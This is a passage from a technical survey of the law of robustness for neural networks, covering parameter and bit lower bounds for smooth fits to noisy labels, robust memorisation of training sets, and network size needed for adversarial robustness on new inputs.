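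Letting the data determine which small network to use, for example by keeping s of the large network's p weights and setting the rest to zero, does little to get around this. The choice of weights can carry information about the training set, but there are at most pˢ ways to choose s weights out of p, so the choice adds at most log₂ p bits per weight kept. The parameter count in Bubeck and Sellke's bound therefore becomes s times a logarithm of p. For a network with a billion weights, the choice adds at most about 30 bits per weight kept, about as much as the value of one weight in a 32-bit format. For it to add 784 bits per weight, the original network would need at least 2⁷⁸⁴ weights.

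Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, measure this information directly. They replace the parameter count with the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the data and the pattern of kept weights, up to logarithmic factors. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if the pattern was chosen without using the data. If pruning uses the data and keeps 5% of the weights, the pattern can contain up to 5.7 bits per remaining weight. Two networks with the same number of remaining weights can therefore store different amounts of information about the training set. This extra information loosens the lower bound but does not guarantee a smoother network, because the pattern could encode the data in a way that is useless for classification.

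### Stopping at the noise level

The law applies only to functions whose training error is below σ², the lowest error the noise allows on new data. Training that stops once the error reaches σ² therefore avoids the bound. With coin-toss labels, the function that is 0 everywhere has an error of σ² = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 0. When the labels are partly predictable, g has a training error of about σ². If g is smooth and has a short description, a small network can be accurate and smooth without fitting any noise. If g is steep or complicated, stopping early removes only the part of the difficulty that comes from the noise.

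Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) as confirmation of the law. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, the share of test images misclassified under attack fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. It rose from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, but only from 25.2% to 26.4% on photographed house numbers with changes measured by Euclidean distance. The results fit the law but are only indirect evidence for it, because Rice and colleagues measured errors on test images, not Lipschitz constants. They also found that changing the size of the network did not remove this rise in error.

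These collections contain few wrong labels, so the "noise" would have to be something broader, such as images that are too difficult for the network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) supports this with an experiment on training examples from which a network could not learn robust classification that generalises to new images. Randomly shuffling these examples' labels did not change the decline in robust test accuracy, and the network still fitted nearly all of the examples, so it had apparently been memorising them as noise even when their labels were correct.

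The law applies only to networks whose training error falls below the noise level. Kumar and colleagues point out that large language models typically see each piece of text only once, so they do not fit their training data that closely.

Stopping early seems to matter less for ordinary accuracy. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, deep image classifiers gain no visible accuracy from it, even when many labels are wrong. One explanation, compatible with the law, may be that a network can fit wrong labels with narrow, steep spikes in its output. An unaltered new image rarely lands on a spike, but an adversary can search for one nearby.

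## Which assumptions the law of robustness needs (2021–2026)

The law of robustness assumes weights of moderate size, isoperimetric inputs, a smooth numerical output, and noisy labels. Since 2021, theorists have relaxed the first three assumptions. The assumption of noisy labels is the hardest to remove, and the law's implications for clean datasets depend largely on it.

### Weights of limited size

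Bubeck and Sellke point out that one parameter with enough digits can select any function from a numbered list, and that the list can contain an approximation to every smooth function on a bounded region. This class has p = 1, yet it can fit data as smoothly as any function can.

They also built a three-layer network that breaks the law. The signs of the d coordinates divide the unit sphere into 2ᵈ cells. If there are at most 2ᵈ/100 random training points, then with high probability at least three quarters of them are alone in their cell and not too close to its border. The cells can be labelled +1 or −1 in 2^(2ᵈ) ways. For each labelling, some function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) gives the right labels away from the borders. Each of these functions can be written as a two-layer network, by a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, and a third layer selects one of them with a single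 adjustable parameter.

For d = 30, this construction works for about 10.7 million points. Ignoring constants, the formula √(nd/p) with p = 1 would give a Lipschitz constant of about 18,000, while d^(3/2) is about 160.

However, the parameter can be as large as 2 to the power 2ᵈ, so writing it down takes about 2ᵈ bits, or at least 100 bits per training point. The network violates the parameter-count version of the law but not the bit-count version, which requires a description of order nd/L² bits.

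The counterexample also needs a strange activation function, and Bubeck and Sellke could not give an explicit formula for it. They left open whether ReLU networks can break the law in a similar way.

### Counting kinks instead of weights

The original conjecture for two-layer networks put no limit on the weights. The usual proof fails in this case because no finite grid covers an unbounded set of weights. Shmalo avoided this problem by describing the network's function instead of its weights.

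Very different weights can produce the same function. For example, 1,000·ReLU(0.001z) equals ReLU(z), and two neurons with weights of a million and minus a million cancel if they are otherwise identical. What the function does reveal is its kinks. Each ReLU neuron switches on at a hyperplane, where the slope of the function changes abruptly. Shmalo merges all neurons that share a hyperplane and moves those that never switch within the data region into a linear term. This leaves

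f(x) = v·x + c + α₁ReLU(u₁·x − t₁) + … + αₖReLU(uₖ·x − tₖ),

where each uⱼ has length 1 and no two hyperplanes coincide.

Near a point that lies on the j-th hyperplane and on none of the others, all the other terms are linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the slope by exactly αⱼ. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the slopes on both sides are between −L and L, so |αⱼ| is at most 2L. For data on a sphere, the bound has an extra factor that depends on tⱼ. Giving two neurons huge opposite weights on slightly different hyperplanes does not avoid the bound, because the function is then very steep between the hyperplanes.

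A smooth function therefore has only small kinks, however large the original weights were. A finite grid of kinks is enough, and the counting argument works as before. For m ReLU neurons, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

ε·√(n / (m·log(mnd/ε))).

If there are at most n distinct kinks, their number can replace m in this bound, so redundant neurons do not weaken the bound.

It is not known whether two-layer networks can come close to the bound when m is much smaller than n. Shmalo trained networks on n = 192 randomly labeled points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on steepness. With m = 24, 96 and 384 neurons, the steepest slopes found were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 1.4 to 0.7. Sixteen times as many neurons made the networks only about 14% smoother, although better training might have found smoother ones.

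The argument does not carry over to smooth activation functions, which have no kinks. Two neurons can compute (ψ(z + η) − ψ(z))/η. As η shrinks, this function approaches the slope of ψ and stays smooth, while its weights, of size 1/η, grow without limit. For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proves the conjectured rate for one, two or three neurons under conditions on n and d, but the question remains open for most wider networks. Even for ReLU, nobody has shown whether the logarithm can be removed.

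### Inputs that are not isoperimetric

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry, and for some distributions without it a smooth fit needs far fewer than nd parameters. Suppose every input is one of 10n fixed points, each at least distance 1 from the others. A model can store one output value per point and let the output fall to zero a short distance away. This takes 10n parameters in any dimension, because the positions of the points are the same for every training set and can be built into the algorithm. The model has Lipschitz constant 2 and fits every label except where the same point appears with different labels.

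These inputs are not isoperimetric, because a smooth function can be 1 on half of the points and −1 on the rest. They are a mixture of 10n components, each a single point, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers only mixtures with far fewer components than examples. With the constants in their proof, even ten components, one for each digit in MNIST, are too many for 60,000 images.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker law for every distribution in a ball of radius 1. They use only the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most 2L across the ball. The lower bound on L is of order ε√(n/p), up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit requires about n parameters instead of nd.

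They suggest that order n parameters may also be enough in practice, and note that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. That network has 20 parameters per image, while each image has 3,072 pixel values. But a weaker lower bound is not evidence that smaller networks can fit the data robustly, and the original law would also give a million parameters if the images varied in only about 20 independent directions. The example with fixed points shows that order n is enough for some distributions, but whether photographs resemble that example is an open question.

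Wu and colleagues also present their theorem as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights. But the conjecture is stated in terms of the number of neurons, and k neurons have about kd parameters, so their bound becomes √(n/(kd)). This is weaker than the conjectured √(n/k) by a factor of √d.

Their second theorem applies to models of any size. Many points in a low-dimensional ball must be close together, and noise gives some close pairs different labels. Any function that fits the data below the noise level then has a Lipschitz constant of at least order εn^(1/d). For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is 39 in three dimensions, 3 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in 784 dimensions. Crowding therefore matters only if the data have few effective dimensions, and in that case a larger model does not help.

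Peter also relaxed the assumptions on the data, but kept the factor d. In this table, Q is the number of parameters times a logarithm, plus a small term:

| Change in the assumptions | Effect on the lower bound | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential instead of Gaussian-type tails | None | Q is at most 61n |
| Mixture of components with different constants c | The average c replaces the largest | Enough examples from a typical mix of components |
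| K outputs instead of one | Smaller by a factor of at most √K | None that depends on K |
| Each input depends on the one before (a Markov chain) | None | n is at least about 2,700·Q/(ε√γ) |

The first row covers log-concave distributions (those whose log-density is concave), such as the exponential distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex body, with a further loss of about √(log d). But since Q can be at most 61n, the theorem shows only that a network with about n parameters must be steep, not that a smooth fit needs nd parameters. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. For larger networks, Bubeck and Sellke had sketched a weaker law with a lower bound of order n√d/p, under which a smooth fit would need about n√d parameters.

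The result for mixtures improves the bound by using the average value of c instead of the largest. If 99% of the data come from components with c = 1 and 1% from a component with c = 100, the average is 1.99, which makes the bound about seven times as high.

For Markov chains, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the influence of earlier inputs fades faster. The extra condition excludes every network with as many parameters as training examples, so the theorem does not apply to the large networks for which the law is most interesting.

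### From smooth scores to labels

The law does not hold if the average slope replaces the Lipschitz constant, because a function can fit all the labels with narrow spikes and be flat almost everywhere else. Bubeck and Sellke note that the mean squared slope of such a function can be exponentially small. The law also does not apply directly to a classifier's predicted labels, which jump at the decision boundary.

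Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, S(f), the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier f labels differently. Their theorem is about a finite class of two-label classifiers, with p now the logarithm of their number. It makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are isoperimetric with constant c and come from a bounded, connected region.
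- The set of inputs with the label +1 includes its own boundary.
- p is at least n, and n is at least of order 1/ε².
- Every classifier in the class has an error rate of at least R* on new inputs, where R* ≥ ε.

With high probability, every classifier in the class whose training error is at most R* − ε then satisfies

S(f) < max{ (3K/ε)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(6K/ε)) },

where K is a fixed constant. If p is about n, both terms are of order 1/√d. A stability that does not shrink as d grows requires p of order nd, as in the original law. Without the conditions on connectedness and boundaries, the first term becomes p/(n√d), and the requirement falls to order n√d.

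The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and its sign is the label, so the earlier argument about smooth functions applies to it. The networks that can be stored in b bits form a finite class with p at most 0.69b. The theorem therefore bounds description size directly, including for networks with rounded weights or step activations.

Networks with real-valued weights need a different measure, because a tiny change in a weight can flip every label. For example, the score w·tanh(x) has its boundary at 0 for any nonzero w, but changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses all the labels. Von Berg and colleagues instead use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. The required model size is again of order nd, provided the weights are bounded.

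Isoperimetry also makes the signed distance almost constant over the data, because the signed distance is a smooth function. A classifier that gives each label to a sizeable share of inputs therefore has a stability of at most order √(c/d), however large it is. A classifier with much higher stability gives nearly all inputs the same label, and the training points with the other label are rare exceptions. Von Berg and colleagues say their results extend to mixtures, which are closer to real classification because each component can have its own label.

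The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. With four hidden layers, the MNIST networks have between about 150,000 and 14 million weights, or 2.5 to 237 per training image. Stability rose with width on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose and then levelled off, while test accuracy stayed around 50%. Stability increased similarly in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in networks with step activations on MNIST.

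At first, the MNIST networks with eight hidden layers became less stable as they grew wider. The narrow ones had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest had needed only two. When all of them trained for seven passes, stability rose with width across the full range of widths. In a separate test on synthetic Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, stability rose with width and then levelled off when the variance was small, but fell in the widest networks when the variance was large. Von Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry.

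These results agree with the law in direction but do not test the figure of nd. The distances are also uncertain, because an attack can miss a closer boundary and so overestimate the distance. Von Berg and colleagues used attacks of up to Euclidean distance 2 and recorded a distance of 2 when every attack failed. Most of these failures occurred in the largest networks, so some of the apparent gain in stability may come from attacks working less well on them.

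Other work keeps the Lipschitz constant but measures errors differently. Bubeck and Sellke's argument already covers bounded losses that change smoothly with the output. In 2025, Das, Batra and Srivastava extended the law to Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), these divergences include common classification losses. For K outputs, Das, Batra and Srivastava's lower bound is smaller by a factor of K, compared with √K in Peter's theorem for squared error. With 1,000 classes, those factors are 1,000 and about 32.

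### Clean labels

Without noise, no lower bound can hold for every class of functions. If the correct function is smooth, a class containing only that function fits any number of clean examples with no trainable parameters. The lower bound for a random lookup table avoided this problem because coin tosses set the correct labels after the classifying algorithm was fixed. Noise similarly adds information to the training set that no class can contain in advance.

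The law requires fewer parameters when the labels are less noisy. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, a share q of them is flipped at random, and a network fits them all. Then ε = σ² = 4q(1 − q), and the law requires about 4q(1 − q)·nd/L² parameters, up to constants and logarithms. For small q, this is proportional to the number of wrong labels times d. This makes sense because a model could combine the correct rule with a stored list of exceptions, each taking d + 1 numbers.

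Wu and colleagues defend the noise assumption with an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. For a two-class dataset with the dimensions of MNIST and L = 1, the law would then require about 6 million parameters, compared with 47 million for coin-toss labels. If 0.1% of the labels were wrong, it would require about 190,000. The 6 million and 190,000 figures assume that the errors are random. If annotators always mistake a certain kind of 7 for a 1, the error is predictable from the image and does not count as noise.

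Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest reading σ² more broadly, as the difficult part of the task. On MNIST, this would be the few percent of new images that a reasonably good model gets wrong. Their theorem does not justify this reading, because σ² is zero whenever the image determines the label, even if a network makes many mistakes.

Von Berg and colleagues' theorem comes closer to justifying it. The theorem requires only that every classifier in the class make errors on new inputs, which can happen with clean labels if the class is too limited. But small error rates make the bound very weak. With ε = 0.02, d = 784, p = n and both constants set to 1, the first term is 5.4, while points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart. The theorem also doesn't apply to classes that contain a perfectly accurate classifier, so it cannot show that such a classifier must be large to be robust.

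Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law may hold without noise. Proving one would require studying the functions that training finds, not only those that a network of a given size can represent.

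## How many parameters robustly store a training set (2019–2025)

Another line of research covers clean labels, which the law of robustness does not, by considering the worst training set instead of a typical one. It studies how large a network must be so that, for every training set of N points in d dimensions, some choice of weights gives the right label to each point and to everything within a distance μ of it. A network with such weights robustly memorises the training set. The inputs need not follow any particular distribution, and the network may be arbitrarily steep between the regions around the training points.

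An upper bound here gives a network size that is enough to robustly store any training set of N points. A lower bound shows only that no smaller network can robustly store every such set, so a particular collection of photographs could need far fewer parameters. Both bounds apply only to the training set, and robustness on new inputs can require much larger networks.

### The robustness ratio

Let δ be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. If μ is more than half of δ, the protected regions of those two points overlap, and no classifier can get both right. The robustness ratio compares μ with this limit:

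ρ = μ / (δ/2)

Robust memorisation is the same as ordinary memorisation when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, the regions touch, so no continuous function can give each its own label.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) explain in *The Cost of Robustness* why only this ratio matters. Suppose a network protects a radius of 0.1 when δ is 1. If we multiply every input by 1,000 and divide the first layer's weights by 1,000, the outputs stay the same. The network now protects a radius of 100 and δ is 1,000, but the number of parameters is unchanged and ρ is still 0.2.

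Realistic values of ρ can be calculated from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images. With the usual max-norm budget of 0.031, ρ is about 0.29 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 for the photographed house numbers.

### Packing labels into long weights

In 1988, Eric Baum proved that a two-layer network with about N/d threshold units, or N parameters, can fit any binary labels of N points in general position in d dimensions. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues observed in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) that four times as many ReLU neurons can fit arbitrary real-valued labels.

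One parameter per label might look like the minimum, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √N parameters are enough if the points are not too close together. For N = 10,000, their construction works roughly like this:

1. The first layers project all the points onto a line and stretch it until neighbours are at least 2 apart.
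2. The line has about 100 intervals with about 100 points each. For each interval, the network stores two very long whole numbers. One strings together the rounded positions of the 100 points, and the other strings together their labels.
3. When an input arrives, the network selects the two numbers for its interval. Later layers read the positions off one after another, compare each with the input's own position, and output the label that belongs to the match.

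This network is 12 neurons wide and has on the order of √N layers, most of which read the stored numbers. With two classes, each label number has 100 bits, so 100 of them hold 10,000 bits, one for each training point. The positions take more space. If the points lie within distance 1 of the origin in 100 dimensions and are at least 1 apart, each position needs about 34 bits, which brings the total to about 350,000 bits. The number of bits still grows as N times a logarithm, even though the number of parameters has fallen to the order of √N.

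As with the random lookup table, any construction needs at least N bits. It also needs at least order √N parameters, however many bits each weight uses, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order W².

If the wiring is fixed and each weight has B bits, W weights hold WB bits, so storing N one-bit labels requires at least N/B weights. For 10,000 labels, that means at least 1,250 8-bit weights or 625 16-bit weights. In networks with ordinary number formats, the size needed for memorisation therefore grows in proportion to N, not √N. Vardi and colleagues prove that about N/B weights are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, for B up to √N.

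Limited precision is an obstacle for the intermediate values as well as the weights, because 16-bit arithmetic would truncate the long numbers as they pass through the layers. Storage capacity is another obstacle. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter in language models, and at that rate 10,000 labels would take about 2,800 parameters.

### Two training points that fix many labels

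Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that robust memorisation of every N-point training set requires a VC dimension of at least order Nd, while order N log N is enough for ordinary memorisation. Since W parameters give a VC dimension of at most order W², this implies at least about √(Nd) parameters, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. Both results hold for a sufficiently large radius, but neither paper worked out how large. Kim and colleagues worked this out with the following argument.

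The k test points e₁ to eₖ can have any combination of + and − labels, and each eⱼ lies one unit from the origin along the j-th axis. One training point, s, has label +, and its j-th coordinate is 1 if eⱼ has label + and −1 if eⱼ has label −. The other training point, −s, has label −. The two training points are 2√k apart. Each eⱼ matches the training point of its own label in coordinate j and differs from it by 1 in each of the other k − 1 coordinates, so the distance between them is √(k − 1).

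If the protected radius is at least √(k − 1), that is, if ρ is at least √(1 − 1/k), a network that robustly memorises the two training points must also give all k test points their chosen labels. Those labels were arbitrary, so the class of networks shatters k points. With N/2 such pairs placed far apart, it shatters kN/2 points. The number of parameters must therefore be at least of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)), up to √(Nd), because k cannot exceed d.

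This effect is strong only when ρ is close to 1. For ρ below about 0.7, k is 1, and the argument gives nothing beyond ordinary memorisation. At ρ = 0.9, k is 5. In 100 dimensions, k reaches 100 only when ρ reaches 0.995.

The argument gives a stronger bound in bits than in parameters, since a class that shatters kN/2 points needs models of at least kN/2 bits. For N = 10,000, d = 100 and ρ = 0.995, the bound is 500,000 bits, compared with 10,000 for the labels alone. A network would need at least 62,500 8-bit weights or 31,250 16-bit weights, while the bound for weights of unlimited precision is only on the order of 1,000. The law of robustness also gives a bound of order Nd bits for a smooth fit to noisy labels, and the memoriser that adds up bumps stores about Nd numbers. The argument here gives a bound of that order without label noise, but only for the worst training sets and for ρ near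 1.

### The width of the first layer

Kim and colleagues use a different argument for smaller ρ. Their training set has one point at the origin with label 2 and d points with label 1, each at distance 1 from the origin along a different axis. The closest points with different labels are 1 apart, so the protected radius is ρ/2.

A first layer with m neurons computes m weighted sums of the d input coordinates. If two inputs have the same sums, every later layer also produces the same output for both. When m is less than d, two inputs have the same sums whenever their difference lies in a certain subspace of at least d − m dimensions.

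Consider an input within ρ/2 of the axis point eⱼ and another within ρ/2 of the origin. Their difference can be any vector within ρ of eⱼ. The network has to give the two inputs different labels, so the ignored subspace must stay at least ρ away from every eⱼ. But the squared distances from the d axis points to a subspace of d − m dimensions always add up to m. Their average is m/d, so at least one of them is no larger than that. Therefore ρ² ≤ m/d, or

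m ≥ ρ²·d.

If there are too few training points to occupy every axis, N − 1 replaces d. The first layer must therefore be at least about ρ²·min(N, d) neurons wide. Each neuron has d weights, so the layer has at least about ρ²·min(N, d)·d parameters.

In 100 dimensions, one neuron that adds up the coordinates can classify this training set. Its decision boundary is 0.05 from every point, which gives a ρ of 0.1, the limit for m = 1. A ρ of 0.5 requires at least 25 neurons, or 2,500 weights.

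However, a wide layer does not have to contain much information. The rule "answer 1 if any coordinate is above 1/2" is robust on this training set for every ρ below 1. As a network, it has 100 first-layer neurons, each reading one coordinate. Of the layer's 10,000 weights, 9,900 are zero and the rest are identical, so a description of the rule takes only a few bits.

### Constructions for every radius

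Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, built a network that robustly memorises any training set for every ρ below 1 in the max norm. It carries the input unchanged from layer to layer and compares it with one training point after another. The network is 3d + 1 neurons wide and 2N + 1 layers deep, and its weights grow without limit as ρ approaches 1. They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network of width two can robustly memorise a given training set, whereas their larger network can be constructed in polynomial time.

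They give its size as order Nd non-zero parameters. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, their formula gives about 12 million. Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix, including zeros, and get order Nd² for the Euclidean version of the construction. Most of the extra entries are zeros in the parts of the matrices that carry the input forward, which takes only one non-zero weight per coordinate in each layer. Zeros that are part of the design need no storage, so the smaller count is closer to the description size. Li and colleagues also count only non-zero weights and need about Nd of them when ρ is below 1/2.

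When ρ is small, the network can first project the points into fewer dimensions. Projecting from d dimensions onto a suitable k-dimensional subspace multiplies the distances between points by about √(k/d), but a ball keeps its radius. The ratio ρ therefore grows by a factor of about √(d/k), and the balls stay apart only if k is larger than about ρ²d.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, worked out this trade-off between width and radius. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, their theorem guarantees a ρ of 1.5·10⁻¹⁰ at width 7, 0.0015 at width 14 and 0.006 at width 26. They also proved that at any fixed width below d, the ρ that a network can guarantee shrinks as a power of N, so Vardi and colleagues' 12-neuron-wide network cannot stay robust as the training set grows. But the constants in this lower bound are very weak. For 10,000 points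 it excludes only widths 1 and 2, and it has no effect at width 12 until N exceeds 10²².

Kim and colleagues combine projection with the packed weights. After projecting to about log N dimensions, their network divides the space into a grid of cubes, numbers the cubes, and looks up the label for each number. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one cube number to the next, and it therefore gives wrong values in a thin strip along each border. If the balls are small enough, some shift of the grid keeps all N of them clear of the strips. This works for ρ up to 1/(5N√d) and takes about √N parameters.

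For larger ρ, the network splits the points into groups and shifts the grid separately for each one. A group of n points allows a ρ of about 1/(n√d) and needs about √n parameters. With n set to about 1/(ρ√d), the N/n groups together need about N/√n = N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) parameters. While the network processes one group, balls from other groups may cross a border, and the network can then mislabel a small part of those balls.

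The slivers can be arbitrarily thin, so a random change almost never lands in one, but an adversary could look for them. In this middle range, the smaller parameter count therefore gives robustness to noise but not full adversarial robustness. Threshold units, whose outputs can jump, remove the slivers without changing the order of the parameter count. With ReLU alone, the construction of Egosi and colleagues protects the balls completely with about N parameters.

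As ρ rises through the middle range, the number of parameters grows from √N to N, while the number of bits per weight falls from about √N to logarithmic. Their product stays near N, so the larger networks store no more information than the smaller ones, up to logarithmic factors.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives the bounds for Euclidean distance. They include parameters equal to zero but leave out constants, logarithms and the d parameters that even a single first-layer neuron needs.

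| Range of ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound before Kim and colleagues | Upper bound of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | N | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | √N | N | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with slivers |
| From there to 1 | The larger of ρ²·min(N, d)·d and √N·min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) | The smaller of N·d³·ρ⁶ and N·d² | N·d²·ρ⁴ |

For N = 10,000 and d = 100, the formulas give these orders of magnitude:

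| ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2·10⁻⁶ | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02, or 1/(5√d) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 6 million |
| Near 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The bounds match only in the first row, where the protection is practically worthless for images. Suppose the inputs are 10-by-10-pixel images, and the closest two with different labels are Euclidean distance 2 apart. A ρ of 2·10⁻⁶ then protects a radius of 0.000002. With 256 grey levels, the smallest possible change to an image shifts one pixel by one level and has a length of about 0.004.

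Near ρ = 1, the upper bound is 10,000 times the lower bound. Kim and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that the bounds match for every ρ, up to logarithmic factors, when d is roughly N or larger. Common image datasets tend to have more examples than pixels per image (60,000 and 784 for MNIST), so the gap remains open for them.

The gap is also wide for the max-norm budgets that experimenters use. The max-norm constructions of Kim and colleagues work only up to ρ = 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10, far below the 0.29 in experiments. The construction of Yu and colleagues covers 0.29, but it has about 1.8 billion non-zero parameters for 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each. The network that Wu and colleagues cite fits the same images robustly with about a million parameters.

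The lower bound on width still holds in the max norm. At ρ = 0.29, the worst training set of this size requires about 260 first-layer neurons. In a fully connected network, those neurons have about 800,000 weights. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the image, so it can have tens of thousands of neurons with fewer than 2,000 weights.

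## The size needed to be robust on new inputs (2022–2026)

A network can be robust on its training images but not on new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. Under a gradient-based attack, it correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images, compared with 84% of the test images when they were unaltered. Bounds on robust memorisation cover only the training images, so they don't establish how large a network must be to be robust on new ones.

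### Protected balls that new inputs miss

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a function that behaves this way. Suppose a small network f is accurate but fragile, and inputs from different classes are always more than 2δ apart. Within distance δ of a training point, the new function outputs that point's label, and everywhere else it outputs f(x). It is robust on the whole training set and as accurate as f on new inputs, but as fragile as f at inputs more than δ from every training point. For N training points in d dimensions, this modification takes about Nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

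On CIFAR-10, balls of the usual radius, 0.031, around training images contain practically none of the new images. When Yang and colleagues gave all the images random labels, the nearest training image with a different label was on average 0.475 away from a test image, and never closer than 0.098. Nine in ten training images have a different random label, so that image is usually also the nearest training image of any kind.

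Li and Li also proved that adversarial training can produce such a network. In their artificial task, each input consists of several patches. One contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the label, and the others contain noise. The attack weakens the pattern almost to nothing. A two-layer network first learns part of the pattern and then memorises the noise in each training example. It becomes accurate, and robust on its training set, but under attack it misclassifies at least about half of new inputs. A linear rule that adds up the pattern's strength over all patches would withstand every such attack. The failure in this task therefore comes from training, and robustness does not require a larger network.

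Their simulation of this task is less informative because the pattern's strength and the adversary's budget are both 10. The adversary can therefore erase the pattern completely, and no classifier could then be right on more than half of the new inputs. This limit partly explains why the network's robust accuracy was 100% in training but only 17.5% on new inputs.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that ordinary training can give low robust accuracy if the altered data are harder to fit, because minimising the error on unaltered examples favours simple features over complex robust ones.

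### A lower bound exponential in the dimension

For some tasks, only an enormous network can be robust on new inputs. Li and colleagues proved this in 2022 for well-separated classes that a linear classifier can tell apart without error. Because a linear classifier is enough for these classes when there is no adversary, the extra size is needed for robustness. Separation alone would not establish this, since they also show that some separated classes require exponentially many parameters even without an adversary.

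Their task uses a grid. Let K be 1/(2ε), rounded down. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates takes one of K evenly spaced values, which gives K^(d−1) grid points at least 2ε apart in the max norm. Every grid point z gets an arbitrary label φ(z) of +1 or −1, and the input is

x = (z, 1/2 + ε₀φ(z)),

where ε₀ can be as small as we like. This is almost the same task as Nakkiran's fragile coordinate with a random lookup table: once an adversary sets the last coordinate to 1/2, the classifier has to know φ(z). The new part is a bound on the number of parameters, which holds even if the weights have unlimited precision.

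The proof assumes that networks with M parameters are enough for every labelling φ:

1. The networks may have different architectures, so Li and colleagues embed them all in one larger network with about M³ parameters.
2. If the networks make no errors under attack, this larger network can produce every labelling of the grid. Its VC dimension is then at least K^(d−1).
3. A ReLU network with W parameters has a VC dimension of at most about W². So M⁶ is at least about K^(d−1), and M is at least about K^((d−1)/6).

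Allowing errors on 10% of the grid complicates the second step, because the networks for different labellings can be wrong at different points. An averaging argument shows that the networks still produce at least 1.26 to the power K^(d−1) labellings on some half of the grid. Producing that many labellings requires a VC dimension of at least 0.05·K^(d−1).

For MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, ε = 0.1 gives K = 5 and a bound of about 10⁹¹ parameters, ignoring constants. The bound is weak when there are few dimensions. For d = 21 and ε = 1/4, the grid has about a million points, but the formula gives only 10 parameters. The formula gives about 1,000 for a single fixed architecture, which doesn't need the first step. By the earlier count of bits, 90% accuracy under attack takes about 35,000 16-bit weights.

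Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks lose accuracy under attack because they cannot express a robust classifier, and that better training algorithms would not help. Their task is poor evidence for this, because a lack of data would limit a learner long before a lack of parameters did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows this with nearly the same construction. With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep every learner's average robust accuracy below 51%. A complete table of the labels would take up only half a megabyte, but the examples cover at most 1.2% of it.

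### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs and handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 10 numbers were enough to represent an MNIST digit. If the data lie on a surface of dimension k, they prove that a network can be robust with a number of parameters of order

(√d / ((1 − c)ε))^(k′), where k′ is of order k·log d.

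Here the classes are 2ε apart and the budget is cε. The paper's abstract describes the size only as exponential in k, omitting the dependence on d. For MNIST, with k = 10, a class distance of 0.737 and a budget of 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹³⁴ parameters if we set its constants to 1. Without the surface, the corresponding bound is about 10⁴⁴⁸. Both are far more than MNIST requires in practice, since Yang and colleagues' smaller network, with two convolutional layers, was 97% accurate under attack at this budget.

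The upper bound also restricts the definition of robustness to altered inputs that still lie on the surface. An adversary who changes pixels freely will usually produce inputs outside the surface.

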